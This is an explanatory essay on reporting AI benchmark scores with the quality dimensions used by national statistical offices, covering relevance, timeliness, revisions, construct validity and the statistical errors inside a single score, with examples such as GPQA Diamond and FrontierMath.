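# Reporting AI benchmark scores with the quality dimensions of official statistics

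## How statistical offices define quality, and how a benchmark score is made

National statistical offices are the public agencies that publish figures such as a country's unemployment rate, inflation rate and population. Since the late 1990s, many of them have judged these figures on several quality dimensions, including accuracy, relevance, timeliness and comparability. Each dimension is a separate way in which a statistic can be more or less fit for its users' purposes. An office that follows this practice describes each dimension in a document that accompanies the figure, and reports where improving one dimension has made another worse.

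AI developers and independent evaluators also publish figures, including benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI systems, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Readers use these scores to compare models, often with little information about how the scores were produced. The statistical offices' framework might give developers and evaluators a structure for reporting them, but this proposal still needs testing. Parts of the framework already have parallels in AI evaluation, though no organisation appears to have adopted all of it for AI scores.

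### From accuracy to fitness for use

Long before statisticians had a framework for quality, they defined good data as data with a small mean square error. This measure combines bias, which pushes an estimate away from the true value in the same way every time, with random error, which varies from sample to sample. For an estimate *e* of a true value *t*, it is the average of (*e* − *t*)² over all the samples an office might have drawn, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Writing from within Statistics Canada, Brackstone (1999) observed in *Managing Data Quality in a Statistical Agency* that statisticians found quality hard to define because they thought they had already defined it.

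The broader idea of quality came from manufacturing. The *ESS Handbook for Quality Reports* (2009), a guide from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, traces it to the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed statistical methods for checking samples from a production line. In the 1940s and 1950s, manufacturers focused more on preventing defects than on correcting them. Over the next thirty years, writers such as Deming and Juran extended this into "total quality management", in which the customer decides what counts as good quality. That tradition's shortest definition of quality is "fitness for use".

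Statistical offices had practical reasons to adopt the definition. Even a very accurate figure doesn't help a minister if it arrives after the decision, and it helps little if it relies on a definition of the family that no longer matches how people live, or if nobody outside the office can find it. Brackstone asked whether an office had information on current policy issues or was "still counting buggy whips". He also argued that once people suspect an office's numbers, debates about policy risk turning into debates about who has the right figures. Eurostat added that most users of official statistics do not pay for them, so unlike a firm's customers, they cannot respond to poor quality by buying elsewhere. The pressure to describe quality openly therefore has to come from outside the market.

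"Fitness for use" does not tell an office what to measure, because it has many users and each may put the same figure to a different purpose. Brackstone therefore divided the idea into six dimensions:

- Relevance: the degree to which the information meets the real needs of clients. Any assessment is subjective, since needs differ and sometimes conflict.
- Accuracy: the degree to which the information correctly describes what its designers set out to measure. Statisticians usually express it through bias and variance, or through sources of error such as people who did not respond.
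- Timeliness: the delay between the date or period that the information describes and the day it becomes available.
- Accessibility: the ease with which users can learn that the information exists and obtain it in a form they can use and afford.
- Interpretability: the availability of the background information, or metadata, that users need in order to understand the figure. It covers what the office measured, how it did so, and how well.
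- Coherence: the degree to which users can bring the information together with other statistics, within a broad framework and over time. Shared concepts and methods promote coherence, which does not require the numbers to agree exactly.

The dimensions affect one another, and some conflict. An office can assess the accuracy, timeliness and interpretability of a single figure, but Brackstone thought it usually had to consider relevance, accessibility and coherence across its whole output. A survey may be relevant only because no other survey covers its subject. A benchmark's usefulness presumably also depends on which other benchmarks exist.

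Users can observe only the timeliness and accessibility of a figure for themselves, by seeing when it came out and whether they could get it. They cannot tell its accuracy from the figure alone, and they may be unable to judge its relevance without knowing the concepts and methods behind it. The office has to supply the information they need to judge the rest, because only it holds the individual records and knows at first hand what its staff did. Readers of a benchmark score are in much the same position, since a figure of "65%" does not show the wording of the questions, the number of attempts, or the software that marked the answers.

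### The European list and the quality report

According to Marker's review *How have National Statistical Institutes improved quality in the last 25 years?*, Brackstone's framework was the first from a national statistical office. Sweden's office and several international bodies followed with similar lists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) kept all six dimensions and added credibility, meaning users' confidence that the producer works professionally and does not manipulate data or time releases under political pressure. Marker illustrated its importance with Argentina, where the government abandoned sound methods for measuring inflation and took independent economists to court. Statistics Canada still organises its quality guidelines around the original six dimensions, though it now calls the last one "coherence and comparability".

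Credibility matters for benchmark scores because a developer that scores its own model has a stake in the result. European statisticians treat credibility separately from their output dimensions. Of the sixteen principles in their code of practice, seven concern the institution (the first is professional independence), four concern the production process and five concern the published output. The dimensions correspond to the last five, so a report that covered only those would leave out who had produced the score and under what pressures.

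The European list also has legal force. Eurostat's *European Statistical System handbook for quality and metadata reports* (2020) reproduces the regulation, which sets these criteria:

- relevance, the degree to which statistics meet users' current and potential needs;
- accuracy, the closeness of estimates to the unknown true values;
- timeliness, the period between an event and the availability of information about it;
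- punctuality, the delay between the target date for a release and the actual one;
- accessibility and clarity, the conditions under which users can obtain, use and interpret the data;
- comparability, the effect of differences in concepts, measurement tools and procedures when users compare statistics between places, between sectors or over time;
- coherence, the suitability of the data for reliable combination in different ways and for various uses.

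Clarity roughly corresponds to Brackstone's interpretability. The larger change is that Eurostat names comparability separately, although both handbooks treat it as a special case of coherence. Statisticians tend to speak of coherence when they want to combine the outputs of different processes, such as employment figures from one survey and production figures from another, and of comparability when the outputs come from nominally the same process in different countries or periods.

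The standard European labour force survey counts people who are waiting to start a new job as unemployed, whereas its American equivalent counts them as employed. Eurostat cites an estimate that this alone makes a difference of 0.23% in the unemployment rate. Neither definition is a mistake. Eurostat therefore assesses comparability from the surveys' concepts and methods, and accuracy from how the surveys were carried out, including sampling rates and data-entry errors. The two are hard to separate when nobody knows the size of the errors. The distinction is still useful for AI scores, because two laboratories can each run a test without error and get different scores purely because their methods differ.

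A quality report is a standard document, published with a statistic, that describes the statistic's quality on each dimension. Under the European regulation, member states must send Eurostat reports on the quality of the data they transmit, and Eurostat must assess that quality and publish its findings. In 2009 Eurostat recommended eleven headings for quality reports. The report starts with an introduction to the statistical process and then covers each output dimension in turn. Later sections cover trade-offs between the dimensions, users' needs, cost, and confidentiality, and the conclusion lists the main problems and proposed improvements.

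By 2020, statistical offices wrote two kinds of quality report. Offices use the producer report to record problems and improvements, and Eurostat uses it to review quality across countries. The user report helps readers decide whether a statistic suits their purpose. Both draw on one template of 19 concepts and 80 sub-concepts, so an office writes each shared entry only once. Some entries are numbers, such as the number of periods since the last break in series (a change of method after which earlier and later figures are not directly comparable). Others are very short. In its punctuality entry for one employment series, Statistics Sweden states that the statistics always come out on schedule, and Eurostat's only complaint was that the entry lacked a link to the schedule.

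A quality report describes a statistic and lets readers judge it. Eurostat treats labels and certificates, which attest that a product or process has met a set standard, as a separate instrument. It is unclear how many people read the reports. Marker cites an assessment of Statistics Norway's online documentation that found much of it out of date and interpreted the lack of complaints as a sign that most users never looked at the detail. Similar reports for benchmark scores are likely to have the same problem.

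### From test item to published score

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, illustrates how a benchmark score is made. *RIP classic benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another. But its procedure is simple, and two organizations have reported different scores for the same model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 65% of the questions correctly. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and obtained a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the difference to the test settings but could not say which ones, because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

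A benchmark score starts with items. Each item is one question or task, and the benchmark's authors supply a correct answer or a way to check one. The items stand for a wider ability, such as reasoning about chemistry, much as the households in a survey stand for a population. Contamination occurs when test items, their answers or close copies appear in the material a model learned from or can look up during the test.

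Next, someone writes the prompt, which presents the item to the model and explains how to answer. The model may have to give only a letter or reason step by step first, and the prompt may include worked examples. Even an established test has no single prompt. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a press report on an analysis by Epoch AI, notes that different software libraries use different wordings and temperatures for GPQA Diamond.

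The harness is the software that presents the items to the model, collects its answers and scores them. It usually reaches the model over the internet, through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the process into benchmark setup and model access, and warns that either can introduce bugs as well as legitimate differences. According to The Decoder, the choice of hosting company is one of two components marked "high impact" in Epoch AI's diagram of the process.

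The other is the scaffold, which consists of the tools, instructions and control loop that let a model act as an agent on a task. Repairing a fault in a large program, for example, requires a scaffold because the model has to read files, run commands and react to the results, while a multiple-choice question hardly needs one. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the outcome, and this repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. A score on such a task therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

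That limit is part of the computing budget, which also covers how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into choosing prompts, scaffold and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one academic-style leaderboard of agents cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 an attempt. A single run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 before savings from reusing earlier computation. In another project, the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, and the scaffold was a major cause. Few evaluators can afford to try every configuration, so a score partly reflects which one they could pay for.

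A scoring rule then turns each answer into a mark. For multiple choice, the harness looks for the right letter, and the rule has to cover correct answers given in the wrong format. For programming tasks, the harness may run automatic tests. For open questions, a person or a second model may grade the answer.

Some evaluators adjust the result. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks, it rescales each score so that random guessing counts as zero. If *s* is the raw score and *g* the score that guessing would earn, the adjusted score is (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). On a test with four choices per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw 55% becomes 40%. Epoch AI also corrects for known faults in the items. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI put the error rate in the first version of the benchmark's main tiers at 43%, and rescaled the scores so that the highest attainable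 one counted as 100%. If a model could earn no marks on the faulty items, a raw 40% would become about 70%. The model's answers don't change, but a reader who sees only one score may not know whether it was adjusted.

Averaging comes next. With *N* items and *R* runs, the plain average is the number of correct answers divided by *N* × *R*. Evaluators do not always use the plain average. When Epoch AI combines results, it takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Both an average and a maximum over settings are reasonable summaries, but the first describes typical performance and the second describes the best performance.

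In the last step, a developer may publish the number in a launch announcement, or an evaluator may add it to a public leaderboard. Readers can no longer see many of the earlier choices. Epoch AI records the origin of each score in its database, so readers can at least check the source, but this did not explain the ten-point gap in the GPQA case. The gap was about three times the margin that Epoch AI gave for its own mean, so chance variation between its runs is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders could not investigate much further without the prompt and temperature used for the other figure.

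### Pairing the dimensions with a benchmark score

Statistical offices have also developed a quality framework for machine learning, but it is meant to help them choose between methods and does not answer the question about benchmark scores. It appears in *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) present it as the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms (QF4SA). *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) lists its five dimensions as accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness.

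QF4SA is for statistical offices that want to use an algorithm in producing a statistic, for instance to sort survey answers into categories or fill in missing values. Yung and colleagues call the results intermediate outputs, and they intend QF4SA to complement the existing frameworks for final outputs. Later work also treats the algorithm as a tool for measuring something else. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, argue for adding fairness as a dimension, and Tam applies the framework to code that an AI assistant writes for a new survey method. A benchmark score, however, measures the model itself and is the final output, so the older frameworks fit it better. Evaluators might still want to borrow one dimension from QF4SA, reproducibility, which is not a separate dimension in Brackstone's list or the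 European one.

The following table proposes a correspondence between official statistics and AI benchmarks. No statistical office or AI laboratory has endorsed it. Laboratories correspond to countries because each runs nominally the same test with its own staff and methods, as national offices do with a labour force survey. Benchmark versions correspond to time periods because users want to follow progress from one version to the next, as they follow unemployment from one year to the next.

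Neither pairing is exact. Common methods should be easier to achieve for AI scores, because an outside evaluator can run every laboratory's publicly available model through one harness, whereas no outsider can conduct every country's labour force survey. The second pairing is looser, because a survey's method usually stays the same from one year to the next, while a new benchmark version changes the items or the rules by definition. A new version resembles a year in which the office redesigned its questionnaire.

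| Dimension | For an official statistic | Proposed counterpart for a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far the figure meets users' real needs | How far the items bear on what users want to know about a model |
| Accuracy | Closeness of the estimate to the unknown true value | Closeness of the score to the model's true success rate on the kind of task the benchmark represents, under stated conditions |
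| Timeliness | Delay between the period described and publication | Delay between the release of a model version and the publication of its score |
| Punctuality (European list) | Delay between the target date and the actual release | The same, where an evaluator has announced a date |
| Accessibility | Ease of finding and obtaining the figure | Ease of finding the score and, where possible, the results for each item |
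| Interpretability ("clarity" in the European list) | Metadata on concepts, methods and accuracy | A published account of the prompt, harness, scaffold, computing budget, scoring rule and averaging |
| Coherence | Whether users can combine figures from different processes | Whether users can combine scores from different benchmarks, for example in an index |
| Comparability between countries | How far a difference between two countries' figures reflects the countries and not their methods | Cross-lab comparability: how far a difference between scores for two developers' models reflects the models and not the testing |
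| Comparability over time | How far a change between two periods reflects a real change | How far a change in scores between two benchmark versions reflects the models and not the revision |

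## Relevance and timeliness: what a score is for and how long it stays useful

Statistical offices assess relevance by studying their users. Eurostat tells an office to list its users, work out what each group needs, and decide whose needs come first when they conflict. Government policy makers may rank ahead of academic researchers, for instance. The office has to find out what users do with the figures as well as ask what they want, because many users don't know which data exist or which would help them.

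It then compares the figure it publishes with the one that each group would ideally have. Eurostat gives the example of a user who wants to analyse the economic state of an industry. This user would ideally have data on every active enterprise, but the office may survey only large and medium-sized ones, to save money and spare small firms the paperwork. The office has to report this gap, with some estimate of how much of the industry's turnover or employment the survey leaves out. The gap falls under relevance because the office never meant to cover small firms. If it had meant to cover them and missed some, the problem would fall under accuracy.

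A statistic's definition may also not match what users want to measure. The European Union's harmonised consumer price index measures inflation, so Eurostat considers it inappropriate to criticise the index for not measuring the cost of living. Where users prefer different definitions, as they do with unemployment, Eurostat advises statistical offices to show how much the result changes with the definition.

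### A buyer, a regulator and a forecaster

Users of benchmark scores have equally different needs. For example, a tax office might want to buy a model to draft replies to letters from the public. Ideally, it would know what share of its own letters the model handles acceptably with the software and budget the office will use, and what each reply costs. The score in a launch announcement probably comes from general questions, under settings the developer chose.

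A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know something close to the most a determined and skilled person could get the model to do. Typical performance is less useful for this decision. A score obtained with weak elicitation can badly mislead the regulator, because a low score may reflect the testers' lack of effort rather than the model's lack of ability.

A forecaster wants to know how fast AI is improving and may not care much about any single model. Ideally, the forecaster would have a long series of scores for one ability, measured the same way throughout, on a test that is still hard for the newest models. In practice, the forecaster has to join short series from many benchmarks.

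These needs conflict because the regulator would like evaluators to use the best elicitation available today, while the forecaster would like them to keep it constant. Benchmark developers therefore have to choose whom to serve first, and it would help if they stated their choice. According to an account that Eurostat reproduces, the United Kingdom's government in the 1980s considered itself the only customer for official statistics, and everyone else benefited incidentally. Similarly, when researchers build benchmarks to compare methods, buyers benefit only incidentally.

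### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Reporting the gap between what a user needs and what a test measures requires knowing what the test measures. A benchmark's name is a poor guide, since many benchmarks are named after a broad ability such as "reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is narrower than relevance, because an excellent test of chess ability has high construct validity even if the tax office has no use for it.

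Statisticians know that an office can count recorded offences quite accurately without measuring how unsafe a place is. In 2001 the French prime minister asked for a new tool to measure "unsafeness" from juvenile delinquency that would go beyond counting offences. Eurostat's discussion of the consumer price index explains that statisticians have to define the target first, because without a precise one it is "impossible to say by how much it has been missed".

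Psychologists break construct validity into several narrower checks. A test of reasoning has face validity if it looks like a test of reasoning, and content validity if its items cover all the important parts of reasoning. Ecological validity concerns the test's link to real settings, and predictive validity its link to later performance. Convergent validity requires the scores to agree with those from other reasoning tests, and discriminant validity requires them not to correlate strongly with scores from tests of something else, such as general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these last two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

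*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445. To be included, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark for language models or substantially modify an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon (the ability of interest), the task, the scoring metric and the paper's claims.

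They found weaknesses at every link:

- Phenomenon: 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the papers, then, had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested case.
- Task: fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- Choice of items: 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data were at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part.
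- Claims: 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. About a third compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and a similar share compared the models with people.

Convenience sampling can distort a score in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses its questions will not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. Statistical offices have the same problem with administrative records, such as tax files, because somebody else chose the definitions for another purpose.

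A benchmark can also measure one thing well but become known for measuring another. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, was introduced as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a wrong answer might reflect a failure in any of them. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that treating it as a test of "logical reasoning" stretches the interpretation too far. A relevance statement for GSM8K would therefore need to cover the claims people make with the score as well as the items.

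The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be the ones that feature in launch announcements. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when the team reviewed 46 of them twice, agreement was moderate (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A more important limit is that the percentages describe only what authors wrote down. A test may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, but a reader who has only the paper cannot tell. Quality reports are meant to solve this problem. Bean and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a checklist based on eight recommendations, which authors would publish as an appendix with an explanation for every item they skip.

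### One buyer's requirements in detail

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on theories of public administration and automation to define what a benchmark of AI agents would need before a public body could rely on it, and measures how far existing benchmarks fall short. The tasks should be realistic, form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and either occur in the public sector or fall under the same legal demands. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups of people fairly.

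The demand for benchmarks that cover whole processes has a practical origin. Reviews of failed government algorithms, such as the Dutch childcare benefits system, often blame designers for focusing on the decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. Discretionary decisions also take up only a small part of a public servant's time, so a benchmark made of isolated decisions would miss most of the job.

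Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers against these criteria, and no benchmark met them all. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, in fields such as the courts, logistics and climate finance.

Pairs of researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, and the model agreed with them only weakly on whether a benchmark was process-based. The authors argue that this does not threaten their main conclusion, because the model was generally more lenient than people and still found no suitable benchmark. The model was more lenient on process and realism, but it was stricter on public-sector relevance, accepting 15.2% of papers where people accepted 23.5%. It may therefore have overlooked a suitable benchmark, but the finding is probably right,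 because any such benchmark would also have to report both cost and fairness, which almost none do.

It is less clear how much a buyer should conclude from it. The criteria describe an ideal, and the paper deliberately ignores whether anyone could build such a benchmark. It suggests treating the list as a measure of signal strength, where a benchmark that meets more of the criteria gives a public body better evidence. General tests can still be informative, for example on whether a model can produce a document in a required format. Eurostat takes a similar approach to the survey without small firms, where the figure remains usable as long as the user knows what it leaves out.

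### Saturation as a loss of relevance

A benchmark can also lose relevance without anyone changing it. This happens when it saturates, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum, as they do on GPQA Diamond. A basic literacy rate has the same weakness in a country where nearly every adult can read.

Suppose one model fails on 1 task in 50 and another on 1 in 500. This tenfold difference in failure rate could matter a great deal to a buyer, but the scores would be 98% and 99.8%, and on a 200-item test the expected gap is fewer than four answers. Luck or a few wrong answer keys could easily hide that gap. Wrong keys also lower the score at which the test saturates. If 3% of them are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%.

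The 98% may be entirely accurate, so readers would not learn of the saturation from a report that covered only accuracy. Saturation affects the forecaster most, because the scores level off while the models continue to improve. A saturated test may still be enough for a buyer who only needs a model that meets a minimum standard, or for one who is comparing small, cheap models that still score well below the top. Evaluators should therefore say which models a benchmark is saturated for, and give the best score so far next to the highest attainable one.

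Bean and colleagues observe that narrow tasks now saturate quickly and that attention is moving to general-purpose abilities. People tend to dispute how those abilities are defined. Replacing a saturated test with a test of general-purpose abilities leaves room for scores to rise, but it may be harder to say what a high score means.

### When the clock starts

For an unemployment rate, the delay runs from the end of the month or quarter that the figure describes. Eurostat also allows the reference to be a single point in time, which suits benchmark scores better. A score describes one version of a model in one configuration, including the prompt, scaffold and computing budget. The natural start of the delay is the day that combination became available to users. If a developer releases a better scaffold six months after the model, the delay for scores obtained with it starts on the scaffold's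 release date. An undated model name is not enough to identify the version, because a company can change the model behind the name.

Eurostat asks for two delays, one to the first results and one to the final results:

- delay to first results = date of first release − reference date
- delay to final results = date of final release − reference date

If a model becomes available on 1 March and its developer publishes a score the same day, the delay is zero. If an independent evaluator publishes a first score on 15 March and a final one on 30 April, the delays are 14 and 60 days. For producers' own reports, Eurostat also wants the average delay over a period of, say, three years, and the longest delay. Evaluators could report both across the models they test. They would also have to mention the models they never tested, because leaving these out would make the average look better.

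Developers can publish scores sooner than outside evaluators, who usually have to wait for a model's release unless the developer grants early access. In the first days after release, when interest is greatest, the only score may come from the developer, which has a stake in the result. Timeliness matters to users of official statistics too. When Statistics Sweden interviewed just over 1,000 of its most important customers in 1997, they gave timeliness lower marks than the other aspects of quality.

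### Preliminary, revised and final figures

Eurostat describes the trade-off between accuracy and timeliness as probably the most common and important. A statistical office can publish sooner if it stops collecting data earlier, accepts fewer responses or spends less time checking them, but each of these makes the figure less accurate. An evaluator can similarly save time by running the test once instead of sixteen times, using only some of the items, or not reading the transcripts that would reveal a fault in the harness.

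For important statistics, offices publish a preliminary figure quickly, then a revised one, then a final one, so they don't have to choose between speed and accuracy. Germany's statistical office releases its first estimate of quarterly gross domestic product about 45 days after the quarter ends. Every August it generally revises the last four years, as slower and more complete sources come in. The results for 2008, for example, became final in August 2012. The office says that publishing faster means it has to revise more.

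A revision is the later estimate minus the earlier one. If an office publishes a figure *k* times, as *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on up to the final *X*ₖ, the total revision is

*R* = *X*ₖ − *X*₁

A positive value means that the first estimate was lower than the final one. Offices often divide *R* by the first estimate to get a relative revision, but Eurostat warns against this for figures that are themselves percentages, as most benchmark scores are. Suppose a developer announces a score of 72% on launch day, then finds that its harness rejected correct answers in an unusual format and corrects the score to 75%. The revision is +3 percentage points, or +4.2% in relative terms, and readers would confuse the two.

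A single revision reveals little, so Eurostat averages many revisions in two ways. The mean absolute revision ignores the signs and gives the typical size of a correction, while the mean revision keeps them and gives the direction. If a developer revised four launch scores by −4, −2, +1 and −3 points, the mean absolute revision would be 2.5 points and the mean revision −2. A mean that stayed negative would suggest that the developer's launch scores tend to overstate its models' performance, but four revisions are too few to establish this. For the absolute measure, Eurostat recommends at least 20 estimates in a quarterly series and 30 in a monthly one, and it calls for a statistical test before revisions are described as biased. A developer that publishes a dozen scores with each model would reach 20 quickly, although scores from one launch may share the same fault and so provide less evidence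 than independent ones.

The calculation makes sense only if both figures measure the same thing. The ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA scores is not clearly a revision, because the later score came from another organisation and the difference could reflect method as much as error. When the test itself changes, as when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, the old and new scores are no longer based on the same items. A small revision also doesn't guarantee that the final figure is correct. Eurostat treats small revisions as a sign of accuracy only on the assumption that later estimates use better sources. If a developer repeats a flawed test and gets the same number, the revision is zero even though the test is still flawed.

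Statistical offices also separate planned revisions from unplanned ones, which usually follow the discovery of a mistake. They announce planned revisions in advance so that users expect the number to change. For unplanned revisions, Eurostat wants the quality report to list the mistakes of the past several years and the steps taken to prevent more. A developer could announce a revision in advance by labelling a launch-day score "preliminary" and giving the date of the next figure. Independent evaluators may have to adopt this practice first, because developers get attention from a launch and have little incentive to plan for a correction two months later that would mostly embarrass them.

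### Whether slow evaluation is worth doing

If a developer replaces its model every four months and a careful evaluation takes three, buyers have one month to use the result. If the evaluation takes five, they have none. By this reasoning, slow evaluation is a waste of effort, and evaluators should focus entirely on speed.

A late score is still useful to a forecaster because it adds a point to the series, just as economists still need a final figure for Germany's output in 2008 to work out how fast the economy has grown since. Much of the slow work also does not have to be repeated for each model. Evaluators can define the ability, choose representative items and check the answer keys once for each benchmark, before the next model exists.

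Slow evaluation can also show how far to trust fast evaluation. Eurostat once estimated a set of manufacturing statistics three months after the end of the year, although countries had up to 18 months to deliver the final data. It found that its estimates of EU totals very often differed from the final figures by less than the final figures' margin of error, so users could rely on the early estimates with some confidence. Similarly, if evaluators knew that a developer's launch scores usually fell by two points on careful testing, a buyer could allow for this on the day of the next launch. The allowance would be less reliable if the new model needed a very different scaffold, or if the developer had changed how it tests.

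The objection is stronger for a regulator, who has to decide about a particular model. An average correction from earlier models is weak evidence about whether this one can do something dangerous, and thorough results that arrive after the release may come too late to prevent harm. The better solution here is to give evaluators access before the release, so that they can finish the slow work by the time the decision is due.

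## Accuracy: the errors inside a single score

Careful evaluation takes time largely because a score can be wrong in several ways at once, and they need different remedies. Statistical offices report these errors under "accuracy", but AI researchers also use that word for the share of items a model gets right. A model can have 70% accuracy in the researchers' sense on a test with so many wrong answer keys that the 70% is far from the true value. From here on, "score" means the share of correct answers, and "accuracy" means how close the score is to the true value.

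*The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains bias and variance by imagining the same survey repeated 1,000 times. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 results and the true value. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. The equivalent for a benchmark would be 1,000 evaluators who each collect their own items of the same kind and test the same model on them.

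These repetitions also show why the mean square error equals the squared bias plus the variance. As before, *e* is the score from one repetition and *t* the true value. If *m* is the average of *e* over all repetitions, the error splits into a random part and a constant part:

*e* − *t* = (*e* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring this and averaging over the repetitions produces a cross term, which is zero because *e* − *m* averages zero. What remains is

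mean square error = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*e* − *m*)² = bias² + variance

An evaluator can estimate the variance from a single test. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 70% on 500 items, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 66% to 74%.

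This calculation leaves out bias, which can easily matter more. Suppose one evaluator collects 2,000 items without checking the answer keys, and errors in the keys lower the score by 3 points. Another checks every key but collects only 500 items. The standard errors are about 1.0 and 2.0 points. The root mean square error is about 3.2 points for the large test and 2.0 for the small one, so the small test is more accurate. If the wrong keys lowered the score by only 1 point, the large test would be more accurate, with a root mean square error of about 1.4 points. Bit by Bit therefore warns researchers against a single-minded focus on bias. But adding items reduces only the random error. A larger sample cannot reduce the bias that systematic errors cause, according to Statistics Canada's guidance on survey errors.

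Many benchmark reports leave out even the standard error. The software introduced in *evalci* (2026) calculates it using only methods that are decades old. According to the paper, researchers have largely treated evaluation as a deterministic measurement and published the result without an error bar.

### These items, or all items of the kind

How far a score is from the truth depends on which true value it is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible values in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as AI 800-3. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all potential items similar to those. Both terms use "accuracy" in the AI researchers' sense.

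Most readers want the generalized figure. The tax office that needs help with its letters cares about 500 particular test questions only as evidence about other questions. But an engineer checking whether a software update changed a model's answers may care only about the fixed set.

The choice of target determines which random errors matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of item scores into two parts. One part comes from the selection of items, since a different draw would have been easier or harder. The other comes from the model, which may answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Rerunning the test on the same items averages out the prediction noise but leaves the data noise unchanged.

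In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across items from 0 to 100%. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. On a test of 500 items, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per item | For these 500 items | For all items of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
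| No limit | 0 | 1.3 |

With enough runs, an evaluator can measure the model's performance on these 500 items as precisely as needed, but only more items can bring the error in the generalized figure below 1.3 points. A common mistake is to treat four runs of 500 items as 2,000 independent answers. Miller points out that this violates the formula's assumption of independence, because answers to the same question are related.

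Some evaluators lower the temperature instead, so that the model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it can add bias. On a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the expected score at the normal temperature is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which raises the expected score to 75%. Repeated runs then give the same score, but it is 8 points too high for anyone who will use the model at its normal temperature.

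NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows what happens when evaluators confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the item results by √*n*. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling items, which the evaluator has declared fixed. Two models may also differ significantly on the benchmark's items but not on the wider population of items. If a report doesn't name its target, readers can't tell which claim it supports.

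NIST recommends considering another method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. Such a model estimates how able each AI system is and how hard each question is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, writes a model of this type as

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty + interaction

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer and the interaction allows a system to be unusually good or bad at a particular question. The difficulties are random draws from a population, and this connects the questions in the test to the ones outside it.

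Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on added assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check.

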